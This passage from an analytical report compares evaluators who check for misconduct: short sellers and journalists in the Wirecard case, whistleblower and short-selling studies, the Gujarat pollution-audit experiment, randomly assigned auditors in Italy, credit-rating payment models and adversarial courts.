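The evidence about the partners came from journalists and insiders rather than short sellers. The FT noticed the first discrepancies in published accounts, insiders supplied internal documents, and reporters checked them by visiting offices and contacting clients. The insiders were risking their jobs, and nothing in the official record suggests that they were betting on the share price. Journalists fall somewhere between independent and opposed evaluators, because a fraud makes a better story than an honest company, but they don't profit when the shares fall.

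The short sellers helped to keep the question open, since *Manager Magazin* cited Zatarra's report as well as the FT's articles. In *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*, a study for the European Parliament, Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues (2020) defend short selling more broadly. They argue that it makes share prices reflect bad news, and that an early, large fall in Wirecard's price might have made banks, rating agencies and supervisors look harder at the company. This is plausible, but the case can't confirm it because the price recovered after each attack.

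Only the banks' answer settled the matter. The short sellers and reporters had a motive to look, but they could not have obtained that answer because a bank will not tell them what is in somebody else's account. EY had access but little motive to use it. The critics could still raise the pressure until somebody with access asked the right question, which took five years from the FT's first articles.

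### Why the judges did not believe them

Investors, the regulator and the prosecutors all had to judge the accusations. Most investors had no way to check the partner business themselves and relied on EY. When *Manager Magazin* put the discrepancies to analysts in 2017, one replied that billing at Wirecard was "incredibly complex and difficult to understand". The critics' motives were also well known, and investors who had ignored the critics made money each time the share price recovered.

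BaFin and the prosecutors concentrated on who had profited from the accusations. This is relevant to market manipulation but is little evidence of whether the accusations are true, since a short seller can profit either way. FREP was initially responsible for examining whether they were true, but the division of labour worked badly. ESMA found that BaFin and FREP disagreed about their roles in cases of suspected fraud. It also found that BaFin's accounting team had missed relevant press articles, including some that had sent the share price down sharply.

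Jakubeit thinks BaFin knew about the articles and dismissed them. He sees a bias towards a successful German company and points to BaFin's remarks about foreign speculators. ESMA considered whether the finance ministry had influenced BaFin, which reported to it often and in detail. It judged that the risk of influence was real but found no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered. ESMA also noted that some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded in Wirecard securities.

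ESMA's review covered the supervision of accounts but left out short selling and market abuse, which is a large gap. ESMA had itself approved the ban on short selling. The investors' association BETTER FINANCE (2020) complained on the day the review came out that ESMA had not examined how BaFin handled the warnings in the press.

Langenbucher and colleagues, one of whom sits on BaFin's supervisory board, warn against hindsight. A supervisor hears from many accusers. Some are well informed, some are merely angry with a former employer, and some are trying to move the share price. It is often clear only afterwards who was right. This is the best defence of BaFin, and it explains why the regulator did not simply believe Zatarra.

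It is a weaker excuse for not checking, because BaFin could have asked for another examination in 2017 or 2018 without deciding whom to trust. Jakubeit points out that this would have required only a change of priorities. It is less clear whether another examination would have worked. ESMA thought that BaFin and FREP might have lacked the power to demand information from auditors and others, and an examiner who depends on the company for documents can receive forged ones.

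### The courts in late 2026

The Munich trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, began in December 2022 and is almost over. Braun, who has been in custody since July 2020, denies the charges. He says the partner business was real and that others, led by the former sales chief Jan Marsalek, stole the profits without his knowledge. Marsalek disappeared in 2020. Oliver Bellenhaus, a co-defendant and the prosecution's main witness, has confirmed most of the charges.

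In September 2026 the presiding judge said that extensive inquiries had found no sign that the partner business existed or that anyone had embezzled its profits, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The court also warned Braun that it may confiscate almost €39 million if it convicts him. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that the court plans to give its verdict on Braun and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027, after the prosecutors request sentences. Moechel (2026), in *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, puts the total damage at about €24 billion.

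The courts have not settled whether EY owes investors anything. Thousands of shareholders had hoped that a single model case would decide their common questions, but in October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the case against EY was inadmissible. Schebitz (2026), in *Wirecard*, explains that the old version of the law on such cases did not cover claims against an auditor. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether EY had done its job properly. The investors' lawyers welcomed it and want to resume the suspended individual lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) still expects about 50,000 shareholders to recover nothing.

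## How often short sellers find fraud, and how they abuse their position

Wirecard is only one case, but researchers can estimate how often short sellers find fraud by taking a list of known frauds and tracing who exposed each one. Dyck, Morse and Zingales did this for large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007).

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The study covers frauds reported between 1996 and 2004 at companies with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues drew their cases from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out suits that a court dismissed or the company settled for a small sum. They then identified who first revealed each fraud. They revised the figures for the version published in 2010.

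| Who exposed the fraud | 2007 version | 2010 version |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| Media | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% | 7% |

The SEC is the main regulator of American stock markets, and the industry regulators oversee particular businesses, such as energy or healthcare. The auditors' share changed most between the versions, but in both, employees exposed the largest share of the frauds, which was still less than a fifth.

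Short sellers came second in the later figures, with 14.5%, just ahead of stock analysts with 13.8%, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). The article gives these as percentages of 216 frauds, but no whole number of cases out of 216 comes to 14.5%. They are probably percentages of only the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, so short sellers' share of all 216 would be lower. Even so, short sellers exposed about twice as many frauds as the SEC, although they lack its power to demand documents.

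Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for auditors and company boards, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud exposed only 35% of the cases. Afterwards they exposed slightly more than half.

The study can't include frauds that nobody reported, so it doesn't show what share of frauds short sellers, or anyone else, miss. Shareholders usually sue after a share price has fallen, so the sample over-represents frauds that a short seller can profit from. Because Dyck and colleagues removed the weak cases, the study also doesn't show how often short sellers accuse honest companies.

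### Rewards for employees

Employees often know about a fraud long before outsiders do, but they have good reasons to keep quiet. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues found that a better reputation was generally a weak incentive to expose fraud, except for journalists working on large cases. Money did help explain why employees came forward.

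Evidence on whether money leads people to expose fraud comes from frauds against the government. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30% of whatever it recovers. This reward matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample and 14% of those in other industries. The reward may not account for the whole difference, because healthcare fraud may also be easier for employees to notice. A billing clerk, for example, can see an invoice for a treatment that nobody received.

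The rewards did not lead to more frivolous lawsuits. One likely reason is that the employee earns nothing until the government recovers money, and by then officials or a court have usually examined the accusation, but a short seller can make money as soon as other investors believe one. The False Claims Act also rewards people who already have access to the evidence, which Wirecard's short sellers lacked. Dyck and colleagues suggested offering similar rewards for reporting other corporate fraud, and in 2010 Congress created a programme under which the SEC pays whistle-blowers a share of the penalties it collects.

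### Betting on a fraud without exposing it

A short seller who discovers a fraud can keep quiet, sell the shares short and wait for someone else to expose it. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, looked for signs of such selling in short interest, the number of a company's shares that investors have sold short and not yet bought back. American exchanges publish the totals, so other investors can see that people are betting against a company, but not why.

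Karpoff and Lou studied companies that had misstated their accounts and compared their short interest with the level expected for similar companies. The excess rose steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and rose more when the misconduct was severe. Some short sellers therefore seem to have noticed a problem more than a year before the public did. When short selling was heavier, the misconduct was discovered sooner and the share price rose less while the accounts were false. Investors who bought the shares without knowing about the fraud therefore overpaid by less.

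A count of who exposed each fraud can therefore understate what short sellers contribute. If a short seller tips off a journalist who checks the story and publishes it, Dyck and colleagues credit the media. A jump in short interest might also prompt an analyst to ask harder questions. But short sellers may have made no difference in some cases. If they react to the same warning signs that later alert a regulator, short interest will rise before the regulator acts, even if the regulator never looks at it. Karpoff and Lou's results fit either explanation.

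High short interest is also weak evidence of fraud at any particular company. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 companies are misstating their accounts, and short interest is unusually high at 12 of them and at 98 (10%) of the 980 honest companies. Of the 110 companies with high short interest, 98 are therefore honest. A short seller who bets against one of those 98 isn't necessarily accusing it of anything, since a share can be overpriced without fraud.

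### An experiment with short-selling rules

It is hard to measure whether short sellers make companies more honest, because short sellers choose their targets. *Can Short Sellers Constrain Opportunistic Non-GAAP Reporting?* (Christensen, Liao and Ouyang, 2021) describes this problem for companies that report flattering profit figures under their own definitions instead of standard accounting rules. Short sellers bet against such companies more often, but this doesn't show whether the bets restrain the companies or are only a response to the flattering figures.

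An SEC experiment seemed to solve the problem. American exchanges had long applied "price tests", which prevented investors from selling short while a share price was falling. On the New York Stock Exchange, for example, if the last trade had taken a share from $20.00 down to $19.99, a short seller had to wait for a buyer at a higher price. In July 2004, under rules called Regulation SHO, the SEC announced that it would suspend these tests for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American companies. The experiment ran from 2005 to 2007. Since the SEC had not picked the companies for their honesty or their prospects, any later difference between the two groups should have come from the rule change.

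*Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) used the experiment to study earnings manipulation. One of its measures was discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received in cash, and they are discretionary when the company's growth and equipment don't explain them. Managers can inflate profits by recording sales early or by underestimating how many customers will fail to pay.

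Discretionary accruals fell at the companies without price tests and returned to their old level when the experiment ended. These companies also became less likely to beat profit targets by a tiny margin, which is a common sign of manipulation. They were more likely to be caught for frauds that had begun before the experiment. Fang and colleagues concluded that short selling, or the prospect of it, discourages manipulation and helps detect fraud.

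Black, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, questioned effects of this kind by testing how the new rule could have caused them. The rule gave managers a reason to change their bookkeeping only if it increased short selling, lowered share prices or at least made managers worry about short sellers. According to *Specification Choice in Randomized and Natural Experiments* (2020), early studies of the experiment had found modest effects on how the shares traded but none on short interest or share prices. Black and colleagues found no evidence for the causal channels they examined. They then re-ran the main tests from four studies that had reported indirect effects, using one common method and a sample close to the SEC's actual list, and found very little support for the original results.

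Their explanation is that even when an experiment is random, researchers still choose which companies to leave out, which years to compare and which other factors to adjust for. In a follow-up, *The Road to False Positives*, Black, Desai and colleagues tried to reproduce the published figures by following each study's description of its method as closely as they could. They still found large gaps between their figures and the published ones, and inferred that the studies depended on choices that their descriptions did not make clear.

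Another problem was that many studies used the same rule change as their experiment. *Short-Sale Constraints and Corporate Investment* cites a warning by Heath and colleagues that reusing an experiment this way will produce some spurious results. If the rule change had affected nothing and researchers tested 100 outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance, and those five would be the easiest to publish.

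The claim that easier short selling made managers more honest is therefore doubtful. Christensen and colleagues relied on the same experiment, so the criticism could also apply to their study. It doesn't affect Karpoff and Lou's finding that short sellers tend to bet against dishonest companies before the public learns of the misconduct, because that finding doesn't depend on the experiment. But it remains unclear how much this deters misconduct. Suspending the price tests was a weak way to measure deterrence, because they usually delayed short sales instead of preventing them.

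### Anonymous attacks and price reversals

Some short sellers publish their accusations, and a few do so under false names. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies, published between 2010 and 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website for investment commentary. In an earlier summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Short and Distort* (2018), Mitts explains that the full collection had 2,900 critical articles, which made it possible to match pseudonymous attacks with similar ones published under real names.

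Share prices fell after the pseudonymous attacks and then sharply recovered. Mitts also found unusual trading in options before the articles came out. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date, so it gains value when the share price falls. Mitts concluded that many of the authors were probably buying these options, publishing a misleading article and taking their profit before the price recovered. The estimated mispricing was $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per attack, which is 0.6% of the value of a $2 billion company.

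Pseudonyms would make this easier because they remove the penalty for being wrong. Investors soon stop listening to a known author who keeps making false accusations, but an author using a pseudonym can switch to a new one. In the bluffing calculation earlier in this report, bluffing without a penalty is worthwhile no matter how rarely the judge believes a false accusation.

However, Mitts measured price movements, and a price recovery doesn't prove that an accusation was false. Wirecard's share price recovered after each attack, even though the company was a fraud. The options trading is also ambiguous, because an honest short seller would buy put options before publishing too. In an online appendix, Mitts considered whether provocative writing alone might have caused investors to overreact, and replied that the purchases of put options could hardly be a coincidence. The purchases are a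 good reason to think that somebody expected the price to fall, but they don't show whether that person believed the article.

Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, published a rebuttal, *Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022). He accused Mitts of misrepresentations and argued that the study's own data indicate that investors mostly regarded the pseudonymous articles as correct. He also denied that the pseudonymous authors' trading had driven prices down. But investors' opinion of the articles is no better as ground truth than the price recoveries are.

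Both men have a financial interest in the dispute. Block earns money by attacking companies, and Mitts has worked for companies that short sellers attacked. The first was Farmland Partners, a property company whose shares had dropped steeply after an anonymous post questioned its solvency. Institutional Investor's *A Top Prosecutor, a Short Seller's Confession, and a Columbia Professor* reports that at least two others, Burford Capital and Banc of California, hired Mitts within a year. According to Lincoln Daily News' *How a Columbia professor became the scourge of activist short sellers*, the first version of the study came out a few weeks before Mitts contacted Farmland. His work for these companies therefore can't have influenced the original findings. Mitts has said that markets need people who bet on falling prices.

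The Farmland case is better evidence of abuse than the price patterns are. The company sued Quinton Mathews, who wrote the post, and he admitted in a 2021 settlement that it had contained false allegations. We can't estimate from one case what proportion of the other 1,720 attacks were false. That would require checking the claims in a random sample of the articles against later evidence about the companies.

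### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left published under his own name and the name of his firm, Citron Research, and often appeared on television. On 1 June 2026 a jury in Los Angeles convicted him of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and of 12 further counts of securities fraud. The fraud produced profits of more than $21 million. The jury acquitted him on four other counts.

The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* describes how Left bet that a share price would rise or fall, then published a strong opinion that pushed it in that direction. Before publishing, he placed orders to close his position as soon as the price reacted. He often used cheap options that expired within five days after publication.

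Such options pay off only if the price falls quickly. Suppose a share costs $50 and the right to sell it for $48 until Friday costs 40 cents. If a report sends the price down to $45 on Wednesday, the option is worth at least $3. If investors need a month to check the report and the price only then falls to $20, the option has already expired and the buyer has lost the 40 cents.

According to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), prosecutors argued that Left had secretly traded against his own public statements. They did not have to prove that his reports were wrong. Fenwick also notes that regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraud, and Institutional Investor's *Andrew Left's Fraud Conviction Raises New Risks for Activist Short Sellers* says he was right more often than wrong. It cites the financial publication Sherwood, which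 calculated that an investor who followed every recommendation in the indictment and held on would have earned 318% before borrowing fees. A few very successful recommendations could account for much of that return, but it would be surprising if most of the reports had been worthless.

We therefore learn more from the case about what Left's readers could infer from his bets than about how accurate he was. Readers might reasonably take a large bet as a sign of confidence, but it is a much weaker sign if the bettor plans to get out the same day, because he can then profit even if the report is false. Left stated in his disclaimer that he might trade at any time, while prosecutors argued that he knew he would and should have told his readers.

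Short sellers have some grounds for objecting. Waiting is expensive, so even an honest short seller may want to take a quick profit. Block argues that the judge misapplied a rule about misleading half-truths, which was meant for companies selling shares, and so wrongly let jurors consider whether Left should have disclosed his plans. Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) reports that the verdict could discourage other short sellers.

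Short sellers have so far responded to Andrew Left's conviction mostly by changing their disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to tell readers that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions when it published a report, and has now added "possibly all", according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. The change helps readers, who can now give less weight to the short position as a sign of the firm's confidence. Some large investors are waiting for the outcome of an appeal before deciding whether to keep investing with such firms.

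Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that Left asked for a mistrial because the jury had filled in an outdated form and found him guilty of an 18th charge, lying to a federal agent, that was not part of the trial. In late August the court still planned to sentence him on the 31st. He faced up to 25 years in prison and intended to appeal.

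### Where short sellers don't look

Short sellers need shares they can borrow, so they can rarely bet against a private company. They may also avoid a small listed company if few shareholders will lend their shares or the borrowing fee is too high. High fees do some good by discouraging people who have only a hunch, though they also discourage people with a sound but modest case.

A short seller also needs the flaw to lower the share price, preferably soon. Cheating customers may make a company more profitable, and a short seller who bets against it loses money until somebody exposes the practice and investors care. The same is true of a fraud that managers can hide for another five years. Employees who report fraud don't need to borrow shares, and under the False Claims Act they can earn a reward whatever happens to the share price, although a case can take years.

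This selection makes a short seller's record hard to interpret. Suppose a firm looks at 100 companies, publishes reports on the five with the strongest evidence and is right about four. Its accuracy is 80%, but it might have done much worse if it had been required to report on all 100. Its silence about the other 95 also does not mean they are sound, because the firm may have found serious problems at some of them but seen no way to make money in time.

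## Auditors and rating agencies paid by someone other than their subject

Short sellers choose which companies to examine, but auditors have to report on every client, and they see records that outsiders can't. Their weakness is that the client usually chooses and pays them, as Wirecard did with EY. If this is why they miss so much, it would be enough to stop the party under evaluation from choosing and paying the evaluator, who wouldn't need to gain from finding flaws. The best test of this idea is a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

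### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of these plants hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

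The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator withdraw the licence of anyone who filed false reports. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor and make payment depend on the result. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

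Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019), a separate report on the same experiment. The regulator thought the audits were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mainly as a formality.

### A new system for half the plants

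Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly selected about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
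- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

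The new system made auditors independent and rewarded them for accuracy, but they earned nothing extra for finding a violation, so their incentives weren't opposed to those of the subjects they audited.

### False reports and emissions

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the rechecks. These rechecks are the ground truth in the table below, which combines eight pollutants and is calculated from the study's regression estimates.

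| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, 44.3% of readings should have shown a violation, so auditors missed at least 65% of the violations. Under the new system, they missed at least 14%. Both figures are minimums because any false alarms would have offset some of the misses in this comparison.

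Auditors seem to have produced the false reports by writing down readings for airborne particles that were just low enough to pass. Under the old system, 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The new system did not end this, since 39% of auditors' readings still fell in that range, compared with 14% of rechecks.

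In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two and found that the same firm reported more violations at plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution it was 203 milligrams per litre, nearly seven times the legal limit of 30. The difference was 0.30 standard deviations for water pollutants but only 0.05 for air pollutants, which could easily be chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction in "air and water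 pollutants" without separating the two.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Several very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reason to think these readings were genuine, since the same plants had records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator, which acts as the judge here, used its harshest measures (threatening closure or cutting off utilities) in less than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. More accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mostly at plants that could expect the regulator to act on them.

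### Which parts of the new system mattered?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone, and some parts would probably not work alone. For example, if a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee but plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still get more work.

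The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later than the rest. During 2009, auditors reported less pollution each season at plants in the new system, presumably because the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began at the start of 2010, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect, as long as nothing else changed for these plants then.

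The evidence that the rechecks improved accuracy is weaker. After the colleges rechecked an auditor's work at a plant under the old system, that auditor's reports on plants under that system became more accurate. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting, yet they were less truthful about the plants that paid them directly.

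### Random assignment in Italy

An Italian reform gives better evidence about assignment. Until 2011, Italian mayors could choose the professional auditors who reviewed their municipalities' budgets. A law passed that year replaced this with random assignment, which took effect in each municipality when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had already switched with those that had not yet done so.

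Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 57% got a second term. Afterwards both figures were about 1%. Municipalities with a randomly assigned auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their net budget surplus by 8%, all without cutting spending. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20%, apparently because mayors pursued owners whose evasion they had previously tolerated.

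The improvement was larger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had still been eligible for a second term, which fits the idea that auditors had been trying to please the mayor to get reappointed. But the reform also brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, and small municipalities improved mainly when they got one of them. Larger municipalities, which could only receive experienced auditors, also improved, so the newcomers can't be the whole explanation. Vannutelli measured budgets, not the accuracy of audit reports, so we can't learn from the study how many problems auditors missed before or after the reform.

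Governments have found random assignment easier to adopt than the rest of the Gujarat package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants across Gujarat. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but leave auditors' fees to later guidelines. The rules require an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not mention random rechecks. Even random assignment can be hard to keep. In December 2019, large Italian municipalities regained political control over who heads their audit committees.

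### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, such as a bond. Borrowers, known as issuers, want high ratings so they can pay less interest. Issuers pay most of the big rating agencies, but a few agencies have charged investors instead.

Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging issuers, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

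But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Later defaults are a better test of accuracy than another agency's opinion, and *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh, in which case the switch removed some false alarms.

*Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (Xia, 2014) examines how S&P's ratings changed after Egan-Jones, a small American agency paid by investors, began to cover the same companies. The sample is 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. According to a digest by the CFA Institute (2014), a professional body for investment analysts, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in companies' credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering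 them. By contrast, earlier research found that ratings became more generous and less informative when Fitch, a third issuer-paid agency, entered the market.

S&P seems to have reacted only when Egan-Jones rated a company lower than S&P did. Overlooking bad news that a rival has published is embarrassing, and Xia thinks S&P was protecting its reputation. The period also includes Enron's collapse and the 2008 financial crisis, which could have made S&P more careful anyway, although Xia used three further methods to check that Egan-Jones was the cause. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that company managers also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered them, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate their ratings.

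A rater that the issuer doesn't pay can improve other people's reports, but its own ratings aren't necessarily better. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with the issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones and at best equally accurate. The agencies' skill and resources may matter more than who pays them.

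Investors also have their own interests, since a prospective buyer of a bond benefits from a warning but someone who already owns it may prefer a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) notes that the SEC raised this kind of concern in January 2013, when it penalised Egan-Jones for false statements in an application to register as a rating agency. An investor-paid agency is therefore independent of the issuer but not of the investors who pay it. Unlike a short seller, it is not an opposed evaluator, because it earns no more for a low rating than for a high one.

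Independence also doesn't give a rater time to investigate. Egan-Jones has become important in private credit, where companies borrow from investment funds and similar lenders instead of banks or the bond market. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the firm issued more than 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about 128 per analyst, or one every two working days. This workload limits how much checking each rating can involve, though it doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) describes research that found that ratings in this $1.8 trillion market systematically understate risk.

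### Independence compared with opposition

The Gujarat results seriously challenge the case for opposed evaluators. Auditors who had missed most violations began to report most of them, without any reward for finding one. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a neutral investigator is expensive because the judge can pay only according to the final decision. The rechecks let the researchers pay for accurate readings instead, so an auditor had no reason to prefer one result to another.

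Paying auditors for violations would have needed rechecks as well. Suppose an auditor earns 1,000 rupees for each violation reported, and the colleges recheck 20% of readings. An invented violation earns the bonus 80% of the time, so the fine for getting caught has to exceed 4,000 rupees to make inventing violations unprofitable. Pollution also varies from day to day, so a recheck would sometimes fail to confirm a violation that an honest auditor had reported, and that auditor would have to pay the same fine. Paying for accuracy is simpler when a second measurement can verify the first.

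The auditors in Gujarat knew exactly what to measure and where. Their main failing was not taking the measurements, or not reporting what they found. Rechecks are better at catching an evaluator who lies or cuts corners than a subject who deceives an honest evaluator. Plants knew their audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on those days. An unannounced recheck would then find more pollution than the auditor had, making an honest auditor look dishonest.

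Some deception would fool both evaluators, such as a forged bank statement that the auditor and the rechecker both rely on. The two evaluators might also collude in the longer run, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge. Under either system, about 30% of plants submitted no audit, and the dirtiest plants may have been especially likely not to submit one.

An opposed evaluator is most useful where nobody has specified what to check. A plant that pumps waste through an unrecorded pipe at night would pass both the audit and the recheck, and the auditor would earn the full accuracy bonus. Someone paid for each hidden pipe they found would have a reason to search along the river.

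## Opposing lawyers and partisan experts in court

The regulator in Gujarat could give auditors a list of measurements to take, but a court can't do the same because every dispute depends on different facts. Someone has to work out what to look for in each case, and legal systems differ in who does this.

In an adversarial procedure, usual in Britain and the United States, the parties gather the evidence. Their lawyers present it and attack the other side's, while a judge or jury mostly listens and then decides. *Adversary System* (2018) lists a "relatively passive tribunal" among the typical features of the adversarial procedure. In an inquisitorial procedure, usual in continental Europe, Japan and Latin America, the judge takes an active part in the investigation, for example by questioning witnesses. An adversarial lawyer is therefore an opposed evaluator of the other side's case, while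 an inquisitorial judge is an independent evaluator who also gives the verdict.

Real courts differ less than these descriptions suggest. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) think it is a mistake to explain the difference between American and Continental courts by who gathers the evidence. They put more weight on what the parties do before trial, how each side obtains information from the other, how involved the judge is and who questions witnesses.

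The economist Gordon Tullock thought that adversarial trials were both expensive and inaccurate. In one example, each party pays for 45% of the work that goes into a trial and the state pays for 10%. Since one party is in the wrong, 45% of the work goes into misleading the court. If the state paid for 90% and each party for 5%, only 5% of the work would be misleading. Tullock admitted he had no data showing that European courts make fewer mistakes. His calculation also assumes that the state's investigators use their time well, but in Dewatripont and Tirole's model a neutral investigator may stop after finding evidence for one side.

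### Do lawyers search harder for a client?

Defenders of adversarial trials often say that a lawyer with a client to protect will look harder for evidence. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this on 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in an invented criminal case. In the case, Zemp knocked his friend Adams to the floor of a tavern and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The students had to argue about whether Adams acted in self-defence.

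They had five chances to buy facts about the case, and the price rose with each fact they bought. They then chose which facts to show the judge. Half of them had a client and could earn more if the client won. The others had instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts that a student found favoured the student's side. (Students working for the court had no side, so the researchers picked a party to count facts for.)

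| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by students with a client | Facts bought by students working for the court |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Students with a client searched harder when the evidence was going against them, but across all three rows each group bought about 22 facts on average.

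In a one-sided case, the court benefits from what both lawyers find. When two students opposed each other, the one with the weaker case bought an average of 27.5 facts and the one with the stronger case bought 17.0, for a total of 44.5. Two students working for the court bought a total of 42.5. Less effort on the stronger side therefore mostly offset the extra effort on the weaker side, although each average comes from only eight students. The judge also saw about the same number of different facts, between 18 and 20, under every arrangement.

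Opposing lawyers changed the mix of facts that reached the judge. Students who represented a client presented almost nothing that would hurt that client. When the evidence was balanced, the two sides' selections cancelled out. But when only 25% of the facts favoured one party, 36% of the facts the judge saw favoured that party. Students working for the court passed on roughly the mix they had found.

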